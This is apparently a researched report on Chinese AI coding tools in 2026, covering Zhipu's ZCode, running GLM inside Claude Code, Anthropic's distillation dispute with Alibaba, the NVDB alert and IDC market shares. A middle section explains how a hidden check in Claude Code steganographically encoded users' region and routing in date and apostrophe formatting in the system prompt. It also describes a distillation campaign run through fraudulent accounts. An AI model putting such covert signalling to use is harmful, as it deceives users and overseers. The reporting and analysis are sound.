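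The August article bases its conclusion that Tencent had come from behind on a comparison of two different products, setting CodeBuddy's small share of 2025 revenue against WorkBuddy's millions of web visits in June 2026. Web visits also don't measure users or payments. WorkBuddy received about two-thirds of the June visits to the four Tencent products in the Analysys ranking, so any total that includes it mostly reflects office work.

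The boundary is not exact, because WorkBuddy can also write code. But Jiang said that professional developers with complex programming needs hardly ever used WorkBuddy or similar Chinese desktop agents for coding, and preferred to pay for Claude Code or Codex. A rise in WorkBuddy's traffic after the July alert would therefore be poor evidence that programmers had left Claude Code.

### CodeGeeX and the first ZCode

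Zhipu also has two products that are easy to confuse, CodeGeeX and ZCode. Both were among the tools that analysts expected to benefit from the alert, according to *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026). CodeGeeX, the older one, is an assistant that mainly completes code as the programmer types. It dates from 2022, when Zhipu and researchers at Tsinghua University released a code-writing model of the same name.

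ZCode is an agent tool that runs as a separate desktop program. It first came out at the end of 2025, and Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Lightweight AI Code Editor Z Code* (2025) covered it on 26 December. CodeGeeX placed second in a ranking of Chinese coding tools by 2025 revenue, but readers can infer practically nothing about ZCode from that, because less than a week of the year remained after the report.

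The first version of ZCode was a graphical interface that let users switch among other companies' command-line agents, including Claude Code and Codex. It had no agent of its own, so a Chinese programmer could install it in January 2026 and keep using Claude Code through it. Zhipu was trying to make command-line agents easier for people who disliked the terminal. AI Insight Log's *Z Code Unites Claude, Gemini, and Codex* describes an early test version for macOS and Windows that needed only one API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to a model's supplier.

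Zhipu added controls to ZCode that let a programmer go back to an earlier step in a conversation, change the instruction and run it again. Agents also needed approval before editing files or running commands. In "Thinking Mode", the agent reviewed its reasoning before answering.

By spring 2026 ZCode also had specialised agents, according to Bitdoze's *Z Code Review*. A user could type "@bug-analyzer" to have one investigate an error. If asked to review some changes and update the documentation, the main agent would start several agents at once. Teams could also write their own agents as short text files and share them alongside the project's code.

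### The GLM Coding Plan

Zhipu had found a way to reach Claude Code's users before it released ZCode. On 5 September 2025, the day after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it offered to move Claude customers to its GLM-4.5 model. Telecomlive's *China's AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025) reported that software using Claude through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model, could switch by changing only the address it sent them to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* adds that the offer included 20 million free tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and a cheaper package for developers.

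Zhipu sells that kind of package as the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription with three levels, Lite, Pro and Max. Customers could pay by the month, quarter or year, according to the company's press release, *Z.ai Launches GLM Coding Plan, Making Top-Tier AI Development Accessible to All*. The fee buys an allowance of model use, which subscribers can spend in any tool Zhipu supports, including ByteDance's Trae editor and Alibaba's Qoder editor.

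The allowance matters more with a coding agent than with a chatbot, because an agent sends the model a great deal of text. It typically sends the earlier conversation again at every step, along with the latest file or error message. By October 2026 Zhipu measured this in credits. Its *Overview* of the plan gives a formula for GLM-5.3, the main model at the time:

credits = (6.9 × new input tokens + 1.7 × cached input tokens + 24 × output tokens) ÷ 10,000

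Cached input is text that the model has already processed and can reuse with little computation. If an agent sends 100,000 cached tokens and 5,000 new ones in one step, and the model writes 1,000, the step uses about 23 credits, roughly three-quarters of them for the cached text. A Lite subscriber had 2,000 credits for every five hours, enough for about 87 such steps, or twice as many outside the busiest hours. Since one long job can involve dozens of steps, that might cover only a few jobs. The weekly limit was 10,000 credits, five times the five-hour allowance.

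### A Chinese model inside Claude Code

Zhipu confirms in its documentation that subscribers can run GLM inside Claude Code. According to its guide *Claude Code*, which was online in May 2026, the user installs Anthropic's program in the normal way, gets an API key from Zhipu and changes three entries in a settings file. These are the key, the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and the time the program waits for an answer, which Zhipu recommends setting to 50 minutes. The instructions do not involve opening an account with Anthropic.

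It works because Zhipu's server accepts and answers requests in Anthropic's format. In the earlier example of the shop's faulty discount, the programmer's request would go to Zhipu's server instead of Anthropic's. The steps would otherwise be the same, though GLM might fix the fault differently.

Claude Code is designed to use Anthropic's models, which come in three main sizes called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, so Zhipu matches each one with a model of its own. In the May version of the guide, GLM-4.7 replaced Opus and Sonnet, and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air replaced Haiku. Claude Code still displays the name of a Claude model, although a GLM model generates the responses. Zhipu advises customers not to set these matches by hand, so that it can move them to newer models automatically. A subscriber who joined when GLM-4.5 was current could have been using GLM-4.7 by the spring without changing anything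 in Claude Code.

Zhipu offered this to customers in China as well as abroad. Its Chinese-language guide, *Claude for IDE*, tells subscribers to set up Claude Code with GLM and then install the Claude Code plug-in in VS Code or an editor based on it, such as Trae. A programmer in Beijing could thus use Anthropic's agent with Zhipu's model in ByteDance's editor. Zhipu's *Usage Query Plugin* describes a plug-in the company wrote to let people check their remaining GLM allowance without leaving Claude Code.

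The number of people in China who worked this way is unknown. Zhipu has not said how many subscribers use each tool, and surveys covering only tools would count these people as Claude Code users. Some respondents might not think to mention GLM, since they see the name Claude on the screen. More people in China therefore probably used Claude Code than used Claude through it.

These users had also reduced their dependence on Anthropic. If the company closed their accounts or blocked access to its models, GLM would still work. Their source code went to a Chinese supplier. However, they were still running an American program with broad powers over their computers. The NVDB's alert was about that program, so it concerned them too, even if they had never sent Claude a request.

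### ZCode gets its own agent

Around the start of July 2026, Zhipu released version 3 of ZCode, which it could offer these customers in place of Claude Code. ZCode was about six months old by then, although The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* and several other reports treated it as a new product. The new part was Zhipu's own agent, tuned for GLM-5.2, a model the company had released in June. A user who introduced version 3 on Product Hunt called it the official harness for that model.

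The agent tracks the project's files, command output, open browser pages and change history within one task. GLM-5.2 can take in up to a million tokens at a time, which Zhipu says lets it carry out long jobs without losing context. Like Qoder, ZCode can divide work among several agents, but it did not support Git worktrees for parallel tasks until November 2026, according to Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes*.

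In its documentation for *ZCode*, Zhipu calls the program an "Agentic Development Environment" designed for long tasks with many steps. Users can follow and direct a job from a phone while the computer does the work. *Z.ai Debuts ZCode to Compete With GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic* reports that they can also do this through WeChat, Telegram or Feishu, ByteDance's office messaging app. If the restaurant chain's programmer asked ZCode to replace the payment system before leaving for dinner, the agent could work through the files and run tests, but it would have to wait for the programmer's approval before any action requiring high-level permissions.

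Unlike Trae, ZCode is not a fork of VS Code, and it has no conventional code editor, as the developer Copes points out in *A deep dive into ZCode*. It does have a file manager and a terminal, according to Bitdoze's *ZCode AI Review*. People who like to write some of the code themselves will probably keep another editor open beside it, so Trae and Qoder will not necessarily lose users who take up ZCode.

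ZCode doesn't tie people to GLM either. MCP Directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code* reports that it accepts keys from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. The article on ZCode's debut also lists Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode among the "models" it supports, but these are tools. Zhipu's documentation refers to "multi-framework compatibility", which probably means users could still run other companies' agents in ZCode, as they could in the first version. A programmer with access to Claude could therefore install ZCode and remain an Anthropic customer.

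### Changing the tool and keeping the model

Programmers who already ran GLM in Claude Code could easily move to ZCode and use the same subscription. They installed ZCode, signed in or entered their API key on the settings page, and chose a GLM model from a menu. Zhipu also gave subscribers one and a half times their usual allowance when they used ZCode, an incentive to switch from Claude Code.

They did have something to lose. Claude Code users who were attached to the terminal had to get used to a desktop program, and their plug-ins and personal settings might not have an equivalent. But Zhang Chi had argued that Claude's model mattered more than its harness, and these programmers had already given up the model. If he was right, giving up the harness too would be a comparatively small loss. Programmers who still used Claude's model faced a harder choice. Moving to ZCode with GLM would change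 their tool and their model at once, and any weakness in GLM would show up in their daily work.

A programmer who switched from using GLM in Claude Code to using it in ZCode would not be a new customer for Zhipu, since they were already paying for GLM. But the switch would free Zhipu from relying on a competitor's program to deliver its model. Anthropic could change Claude Code in ways that worked badly with GLM, and Zhipu would have to adapt. With its own harness, Zhipu could design the tool and the model together, as ByteDance already could with Trae. The switch would also increase ZCode's user numbers without reducing the use of Claude models.

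## The hidden check in Claude Code and the alert of July 2026

The NVDB's alert followed a month of disputes between Anthropic and Chinese companies. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. Three weeks later, developers found undisclosed code in Claude Code that checked for signs of use from China, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using the program. Anthropic had already moved to remove the code when the NVDB warned the public about it on 8 July.

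### Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba

On 10 June 2026, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the US Senate Banking Committee. The company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of distilling Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In February it had attributed a little over half as many exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together.

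The operators had concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning (the ability to plan a task and carry it out in many steps), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, which draws on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Alibaba's own coding tool, Qoder, depends on both abilities.

Although the totals are huge, they average only about 26 exchanges per account per day over the 45 days. If Anthropic counts each round between the program and the model as one exchange, an ordinary programmer could use that many on a single task. No single account would have had to look unusual, which fits Anthropic's earlier point that a campaign becomes visible only across many accounts. For the same reason, the totals cannot show how much of the traffic went into training a model. Some of the accounts might have belonged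 to resellers whose customers were writing software, and only Anthropic has the records that could rule this out.

It is unclear whether Alibaba publicly denied the accusation. The company did not immediately reply to Reuters in June. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* reports that Alibaba "denied wrongdoing" without addressing the details, but gives neither the date nor the wording of the denial. On 6 July, Belanger (2026) wrote in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that Alibaba had not commented.

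Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, answered on its behalf in an interview with the state-run Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but Anthropic's complaint was about fake accounts and copying without permission. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument later in the summer, after Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarises the ministry's position that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that distillation was common in both countries.

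Some outside evidence suggests that Qwen models learnt from Claude. Belanger, citing the Washington Post, reports that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested leading models for signs of distillation and found them in most of the Chinese models. One Qwen model repeatedly seemed to imitate Claude and sometimes gave its name as Claude. But these results date from February, two months before the alleged campaign began, so they cannot confirm it. A model can also pick up such habits from Claude's answers on public web pages.

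As Osmonbekov (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the government to treat such distillation as intellectual property theft, and Scott agreed at a Senate hearing that the export rules needed improvement. In the meantime, Anthropic had to rely on its own measures to protect Claude. After the letter, it reportedly closed the accounts of many Chinese users without notice. It had also been using a less visible method since the spring.

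### What the hidden check looked for

On 30 June the Reddit user LegitMichel777 published an analysis of Claude Code's program file. The technology site KOCPC (2026) gives the post's title as "Anthropic embedded spyware in Claude Code — and attempted to hide it from you". The user had found the hidden check while trying to restore a disabled feature. Meanwhile, a developer known as Thereallo was inspecting version 2.1.196 out of concern for privacy and also found it. Thereallo (2026) published the relevant code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* so other programmers could check the reasoning. Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained* treats the two discoveries as independent.

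The hidden check first looked at the address Claude Code was sending requests to. For most users this was Anthropic's own server, and the check stopped there. Some people had set a different address because they bought access from a reseller or because their company routed all its requests through its own server. For them, the check looked at two things.

One was the computer's time zone. The check noted whether the user had set it to Shanghai or Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China.

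The other was the address itself, which the check compared with two lists. The longer list had roughly 147 internet domains by Agentpedia's count, including those of Baidu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Ant and many services that resold or relayed access to Claude. It also contained the bare ending "cn", so every address in China's national domain would match in the code that Thereallo published. The shorter list had 11 names connected with Chinese AI suppliers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

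Claude Code then sent the result to Anthropic through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a coding agent sends the model along with the user's request. Users do not normally see this prompt. The check changed the punctuation of the line that gives the day's date. If the time zone was Chinese, the date appeared with slashes, as 2026/06/30 instead of 2026-06-30. The apostrophe in "Today's" could take four forms that look almost the same on a screen but that a computer can easily tell apart. The form showed whether the address matched neither list, only the domains, only the supplier names, or both. Hiding a message inside harmless-looking text is called steganography.

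Suppose a programmer in Shanghai had bought cheap access from a reseller on the longer list. Each time the programmer asked for a bug fix, Claude Code would write the date with slashes and use the apostrophe for a listed domain. The reseller would forward the request to Claude, presumably without noticing this mark, and Anthropic could then read it. The mark encoded only three yes-or-no facts, about the time zone, the domain and the supplier's name. It did not contain the address, the programmer's name or any source code, though the rest of the request might.

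Claude Code would have marked requests from people who used it to run Zhipu's GLM models. These users had changed the address to Zhipu's, and the list of suppliers included both "zhipu" and "bigmodel", the name of Zhipu's developer platform. But their requests went to Zhipu, which had no obvious reason to forward them to Anthropic. Thereallo's analysis shows no other route by which the mark could have reached Anthropic, so the company probably learned nothing about these users from the check.

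Anthropic tried to conceal the code. It scrambled the two lists so that a simple text search would not find them, and its release notes for version 2.1.91, which introduced the check on 2 April, did not mention it, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Schmalbach, a third developer who examined the decoded lists, said they were "not neutral product analytics terms". Anthropic would not have needed a list of Chinese AI laboratories and resellers just to learn how people used its product.

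### Anthropic's explanation and the removal of the code

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the findings on X almost immediately. Shihipar described the check as "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. The Decoder quotes Shihipar as saying that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". Tom's Hardware dates the change that removed the code to 1 July, one day after the Reddit post. Shihipar promised that the next day's release would complete the removal.

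According to Belanger, The Washington Post found unauthorised sellers offering $100-a-month Claude subscriptions for as little as $12. Anthropic would have wanted to stop that trade even if nobody had trained a model on Claude's outputs.

The dates also support most of Shihipar's account. The check reached users less than six weeks after Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The small gap between the March launch and the 2 April release may only mean that the team began work on the experiment before shipping the code. The check was in place three weeks before Alibaba's alleged campaign started, so it cannot have been a reaction to that campaign. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests another trigger, the American government's decision on 12 June to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, but that decision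 came more than two months after the check was released.

If both sets of dates are right, the alleged campaign took place entirely while the check was running. Anthropic may have used the marks to trace it, or the check may have been so little use that the team was happy to drop it. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that Anthropic has published no dedicated technical account of the feature. Outsiders therefore do not know how many people Claude Code marked, how long Anthropic kept the results, or whether it closed any accounts because of them.

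Thereallo accepted the motive and called the check "not a malicious feature", but objected to the secrecy, arguing that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field and announced it in the release notes. Hiding the signal, Thereallo wrote, "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". An announcement would also have warned the resellers, which is presumably why Anthropic did not make one. The objection is still serious, because users cannot inspect everything such a powerful program does and must take much of it on trust. The discovery was especially awkward because Anthropic had recently fallen out with the Trump administration by refusing to let it use Claude to monitor people in the United States.

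### The bans at Alibaba and Ant

On 3 July, two days after Anthropic removed the code, the South China Morning Post reported that Alibaba would ban its employees from using Claude Code for work from 10 July. Alibaba told staff in a memo that the program had been "recently discovered to carry back-door risks" and that, after an evaluation, the company had put it on a list of high-risk software. It recommended Qoder as the replacement.

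Some Chinese outlets, citing people inside Alibaba, went further and reported that staff had to remove all Anthropic products, including the Sonnet, Opus and Fable models. Tom's Hardware cautiously repeats this. The models run on Anthropic's servers, so employees can't uninstall them. If the report is right, Alibaba probably meant that employees should stop using Claude through any program.

The memo mentions only security, but Alibaba had other reasons for the ban. Belanger notes that an anonymous source told Reuters the company could face legal and compliance problems if Anthropic caught it breaking its terms. Anthropic had also just accused Alibaba before the US Senate, and Alibaba now learnt that Claude Code, running on its engineers' computers, looked for Alibaba's own domains. Every engineer who kept using it could give Anthropic more evidence. The ban also moved many professional programmers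 to Alibaba's own product, just as a similar rule at ByteDance had moved programmers to Trae a year earlier.

These motives would explain why the ban covered the whole program even though Anthropic had already removed the code criticized in the memo. An employer worried only about the check could have told its staff to install the new version.

Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, reportedly sent its employees a similar notice. It had supplied their corporate Claude accounts through an entity in Singapore, according to Tencent News's *工信部发布风险提示* (2026). If Ant owned more than half of that entity, the accounts had broken Anthropic's terms since September 2025. Ant's domains were also on the check's list. Ant therefore had the same reasons as Alibaba to withdraw. Because it controlled the accounts, it could do so more easily than a firm whose programmers had bought their own access.

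### What the NVDB asked for

The NVDB published its alert on its website and WeChat account on Wednesday 8 July. *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026), from the Shanghai business news outlet 第一财经, reproduces the full Chinese text, which is three short paragraphs long. The NVDB calls it a "risk notice" (风险提示) in the official title.

In its alert, the NVDB says its monitoring found a serious security back-door risk in Claude Code. It says the program has a built-in monitoring mechanism that can send sensitive information, such as the user's region and identity markers, to a remote server without the user's consent. It lists the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196.

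The third paragraph contains the NVDB's advice, which has three parts:

1. Organisations and users should immediately check whether they have an affected version.
2. If they do, they should immediately uninstall it or upgrade to the latest secure version, from which Anthropic has removed the code.
3. They should control the outside connections of development tools on their core business networks more strictly, and monitor the traffic, so that sensitive data does not leave without authorisation.

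The NVDB used the word "recommend" (建议) and set no penalties, so the alert was not a ban. The NVDB did not object to later versions of Claude Code or name a domestic tool as a replacement. A programmer in Beijing who had installed the new version on 2 July could keep using it after reading the alert on 8 July. Alibaba's employees could not, because their company's rule was much stricter than the ministry's advice.

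The third recommendation could have had wider effects than the second. The NVDB applied it to development tools in general, so a bank that followed it strictly would also have to check what Qoder or Trae was sending out. But the NVDB named only Claude Code, and a cautious manager might easily conclude that removing it was the simplest way to comply.

The alert on Claude Code came from the industry ministry's NVDB, whose full Chinese name translates as "cybersecurity threat and vulnerability information sharing platform", but several reports blur the organisation's identity. Wallstreetcn, a financial news site, credits its copy of the alert to the ministry and links to the platform's own page. McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, calls the platform the CNVDB, which readers could easily mistake for the CNVD, a separate database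 that China's national computer emergency response team runs. There is also a CNNVD, run by an information security testing centre with ties to the Ministry of State Security. The alert is not a finding by the emergency response team or by China's intelligence service.

### Whether it was a back door

McCann reports that Anthropic responded to the NVDB by saying that the code had been an anti-abuse experiment, not a back door, and that people in China had never had permission to use Claude Code. Neither the NVDB nor Anthropic disputes that the code existed, that it checked for signs of use from China, or that Anthropic later removed it. They disagree about what to call it and whether Anthropic had any right to put it there.

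In computer security, a back door usually means a hidden way into a system that bypasses the normal controls, such as a secret password built into a router. Anyone who knows about it can get in and may be able to read files or run commands. Nothing in the published code gave anyone such access. The check gathered a few facts and hid them in text that Claude Code was already sending. This was covert reporting, which can be objectionable in itself, but a security team would handle it differently from a back door. After finding a back door, the team would have to investigate who had got in and what they had taken or changed.

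The NVDB calls the mechanism a back door, but its description better fits covert reporting. It says the mechanism sends information out, but does not claim that Anthropic or anyone else could use it to get in. The NVDB's wording is also a little softer than some translations. The Chinese phrase 安全后门隐患 means roughly "hidden danger of a security back door", and The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropics Claude Code* accordingly reports a "backdoor" risk. But in its recommendations, the NVDB refers simply to "back-door code".

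LegitMichel777 made a better argument for the stronger word, which was that a company willing to hide things from users, and whose program already had such wide access to their computers, could go on to control those computers remotely or steal data. That is a good reason to be careful with Claude Code, but it concerns what Anthropic could do with the program's ordinary powers. The discovery of the check does not show that Anthropic ever misused them. Much the same argument applies to domestic coding agents with similar powers, whose makers could also change them with an update.

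The published code supports some of the NVDB's more specific claims better than others. "Region" is fair if it means the country, since the time zone and the address together gave Anthropic a reasonable idea of whether someone was in China, but not where in the country. "Identity markers" is harder to match to the code, because the check could suggest that a request came through a particular kind of company but did not identify a person. The NVDB may have meant the user's email address, which Thereallo's extract shows Claude Code could also put into the same set of instructions. If so, it was describing a separate part of the program, which wrote the email address in plain text.

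The alert also leaves out who was affected. Every copy of the listed versions contained the code, but it did nothing on computers that sent requests straight to Anthropic. This exception probably covered fewer people in China than elsewhere, because so many there relied on resellers and other intermediaries.

The NVDB was right about consent. Claude Code ran the check without asking or telling users, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. Anthropic replied that Chinese users were unauthorised, which explains why it wanted to find them but does not justify hiding the check from everyone else who installed the program. The check may also have marked some people who were entitled to use Claude. Thereallo lists companies' internal gateways and research set-ups among the things that would have triggered it, and these exist all over the world.

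The NVDB's alert includes no code or test results, and the allegations had appeared in the specialist press a week before, as CBS News noted. The best evidence for the check is still the developers' analyses and Shihipar's confirmation. The developers could establish what Claude Code added to a request on the user's computer, but only Anthropic knows what it did with that information on its own servers.

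## Market shares and expected gains in July 2026

On 11 July 2026, three days after the NVDB's alert, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese developers would probably move to domestic coding tools faster than before. It attributed the forecast to analysts and cited Cai Peng, a cybersecurity partner at Zhong Lun Law Firm in Beijing. Cai expected more Chinese companies to abandon foreign AI tools because of growing security concerns and China's "strategic imperative" to rely on its own technology.

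Cai, a cybersecurity lawyer, is well placed to judge how managers will react to an official warning, but was talking about companies. Many programmers in China had bought their own access to Claude, and employers could not easily stop them from using it at home. China's policy of technological self-reliance is also much older than the alert. If it was already pushing companies towards domestic tools, some of the expected gains would have come without the alert.

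### One article and a separate forecast

The Next Web repeated the forecast on 12 July, but it credited the South China Morning Post and cited Cai again, so the two articles amount to one source. The Next Web added its own argument that cheap Chinese models were catching up with the best American ones and that price was pushing developers towards cheaper agents. It described the move to domestic tools as already under way, in which case the alert at most sped up a change that had other causes.

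Ding noted in ChinAI that the discovery of the hidden check had dominated Chinese technology news. On 10 July, the day before Chang's article, Huxiu published Zhang Beibei's forecast for investors of which companies would win real orders between July and September. Zhang considered Alibaba's Qoder the most likely to win them, followed by Tencent's CodeBuddy and then Comate, from the search company Baidu. Zhipu's ZCode and other independent tools came last.

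This order depends mainly on how many programmers each company employs. By Zhang's account, Alibaba had to move tens of thousands of developers to Qoder quickly. That would soon show whether Qoder could handle real work, and a good result would help Alibaba sell it to other companies. Baidu said Comate was already generating 45 per cent of the company's new code. Zhipu had no comparable workforce, so it had to find customers outside the company, and large companies and public bodies take a long time to buy software. Zhang expected ZCode to get no further than trials by the end of September.

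Zhang cited Tencent's 2025 research and development report, according to which 90 per cent of the company's engineers used CodeBuddy. That is well above the "more than 50 per cent" on Tencent Cloud's website. Use may have grown between the two counts, or Tencent may have defined use differently in each.

Zhang's ranking does not include Trae, although ByteDance also employs many programmers and had been steering them towards Trae since 2025. Chang's article presents Trae as one of the main alternatives. The two forecasts agreed that domestic tools would gain but differed on which ones.

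Zhang also warned that a company earns no new revenue by moving its own staff to its tool, as when an Alibaba engineer gives up Claude Code for Qoder. A company might also replace Claude Code to satisfy its security department while its programmers hardly used the new tool. Zhang therefore proposed measuring the proportion of AI-written code that programmers keep and the proportion of programmers who stay with a tool after switching. Zhang thought the economics of switching would start to outweigh the difference in quality once domestic tools reached 85 to 90 per cent of Claude Code's score on the first measure in everyday work.

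Share prices rose before such evidence was available. On 8 July, the day of the alert, Zhipu's shares closed 13 per cent higher in Hong Kong and Alibaba's closed 12 per cent higher. Zhipu had the larger rise, although Zhang thought it the least certain to win orders soon.

### IDC's ranking of 2025 revenue

On 16 July Chinese news sites reported a ranking of the country's AI coding market by IDC, an American market research firm. Alibaba came first with 47.6 per cent, more than the next four companies together. 证券时报's *IDC发布2025年中国AI编程市场份额报告*, a short item from a financial daily, specifies that this is a share of revenue. The whole market was worth 399 million yuan in 2025, according to 叶 (2026), in *IDC报告：2025年中国AI编程市场规模为3.99亿元 阿里47.6%份额位居第一*. Alibaba's part was therefore about 190 million yuan:

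0.476 × 399 million = 189.9 million

The same calculation gives approximate amounts for the others.

| Company | Tool | Share of 2025 revenue | Approximate revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qoder | 47.6% | 190 |
| Zhipu | CodeGeeX | 11.5% | 46 |
| SenseTime | Raccoon | 10.5% | 42 |
| Tencent | CodeBuddy | 6.9% | 28 |
| Baidu | Comate | 6.0% | 24 |
| All others | | 17.5% | 70 |

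The ranking covers 2025, so it cannot show the effects of the July 2026 alert or Alibaba's staff ban. It was published eight days after the alert and six days after the ban took effect.

The timing still suited Alibaba. The first reports share whole phrases, so they probably come from a single press release, and the longest, Leiphone's *权威报告：阿里AI编程市场份额第一，超第二至第五名总和* (2026), also praises Qoder's features at length. TMTPost's August article on Alibaba's position in AI coding gives a practical reason for the publicity. Suppliers bidding for contracts with Chinese government bodies and large companies earn points for a market-share ranking from a recognised research firm.

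The reports attribute the 47.6 per cent to Qoder, but Qoder probably did not earn most of it under that name. Alibaba launched the product in August 2025, and a free offer ran until May 2026. Qoder would have had less than five months to collect 190 million yuan, while many people were using it for free. The figure more likely includes Tongyi Lingma, the older assistant from which Qoder grew. Leiphone calls Qoder one of China's earliest coding tools, which makes sense only if the older product counts as part of it. The ranking is therefore better evidence that Alibaba can sell coding software to companies than that programmers are enthusiastic about the Qoder editor.

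The five named companies do not include ByteDance, which makes Trae. IDC knew about Trae, because its *Asia Pacific FutureScape 2026 China AI Excerpt* (2025) lists it alongside all five companies' tools in a chart of tests in C++ and Java. If IDC counted Trae's revenue in the ranking, ByteDance's share must have been below Baidu's 6.0 per cent, or less than 24 million yuan. That would be quite possible even if many people used Trae, because ByteDance mostly gave it away in China.

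### A narrow definition of the market

According to TMTPost, IDC counted only subscriptions that customers paid for separately as AI coding tools. It left out three other ways in which companies supply them:

- **Bundled tools.** A company that rents Alibaba's servers and gets a coding assistant as part of the package adds nothing to the total.
- **In-house use.** Tencent's engineers may use CodeBuddy all day, but Tencent does not sell it to itself.
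- **API use.** A developer who pays a model supplier for each request and sends the requests from some other tool is outside the count.

These exclusions affect the companies differently. Zhipu is the hardest to classify because it sells the GLM Coding Plan as a subscription, but customers use it through an API, often inside Claude Code. The reports mention only CodeGeeX for Zhipu, not the plan. If IDC left the plan out, Zhipu's 11.5 per cent share excludes the business it had used most directly to pursue Claude Code's users.

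The market is much larger under a broader definition. In April 2026 the Chinese consultancy 解数咨询 and its partner D17 estimated it at 2.45 billion yuan for 2025 in *AI编程行业深度研究报告*, about six times IDC's figure. Alibaba's 190 million yuan would be less than 8 per cent of that total, but a broader count would presumably add to Alibaba's revenue too, so this is not an estimate of its true share. Alibaba's share of "nearly half the market" therefore depends on IDC's definition.

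The market as IDC defines it was also very small. TMTPost cites an estimate by Gartner, another research firm, that companies worldwide were spending at an annual rate of $9.8 billion to $11 billion on AI coding by April 2026. Alibaba's revenue from coding tools in 2025, 190 million yuan, was less than 0.3 per cent of that, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the spending rate is later and higher than that for 2025. The revenue was also less than 2 per cent of the more than 10 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expected its AI models and applications to reach in the second quarter of 2026. Extra sales of Qoder could not by themselves justify a 12 per cent rise in Alibaba's shares. Investors must have been hoping for something larger, such as more cloud business, or reacting to other news.

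IDC expected the market to grow to 1.173 billion yuan in 2026, almost three times its size in 2025. If Alibaba kept its share, it would take in about 558 million yuan. If its revenue stayed at 190 million yuan, its share would fall to 16 per cent. TMTPost relays a claim by the technology blogger MacTalk that Alibaba still ranked first by revenue in 2026, as of 16 July, but gives no figures.

The reports do not say whether IDC's forecast took the alert into account. IDC had good reason to expect rapid growth even without the alert, since the main Chinese companies began charging for more of their tools in the first half of 2026. The market could triple because people start paying for tools they already use, so revenue of 1.173 billion yuan would not by itself show that anyone had left Claude Code.

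IDC's method would also miss some of the moves that the alert and the bans were most likely to cause. Alibaba's engineers are in-house users, so their switch to Qoder adds nothing to the market IDC measures. A programmer who already paid for GLM and moved from Claude Code to ZCode could keep the same subscription. If a company cancelled its Claude accounts and bought separate Qoder subscriptions for its staff, the method would register the purchase, but as market growth rather than a loss for Claude Code, because the company's earlier payments had gone to Anthropic or a reseller, which IDC probably did not count as part of the Chinese market.

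### Accounts and active users

ByteDance said Trae had over 6 million registered users and 1.6 million monthly active users at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web. Registered users include anyone who has ever opened an account. On ByteDance's figures, only about a quarter of the people who had signed up used Trae at least once in a given month.

Both numbers are worldwide. The Chinese brokerage 信达证券 (2026) says in a report on AI coding companies that Trae had users in nearly 200 countries and regions. ByteDance's totals combine the Chinese and international editions, so they give only an upper limit on the number of Chinese users. The distinction matters because, for most of 2025, only the international edition had the attraction of access to Claude.

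Trae had passed one million monthly users by May 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance’s Trae reaches usage milestone* (2025). It therefore grew by about 60 per cent in the following seven months. If it had kept adding users at the same pace, it would have passed 2 million around the middle of 2026 even without the NVDB alert.

Alibaba's claim for Qoder is vaguer. Reports on 16 July gave it more than 5 million users worldwide and hundreds of thousands of client companies, including the carmaker FAW and the brokerage CITIC Securities. Sina Finance's news feed carries the same numbers in almost the same words, so it is not a second source. None of the reports specifies whether "users" means registered accounts, installations or regular users. The figure is lower than Trae's half a year earlier if it counts registered accounts, but about three times Trae's if it counts monthly active users.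 Registered accounts are the more plausible reading, because large round totals announced for publicity are usually cumulative.

Huxiu gives Baidu's figure for Comate as more than 1.1 million "enterprise users" (企业用户), which could mean companies or people who work for them.

### WorkBuddy's visits

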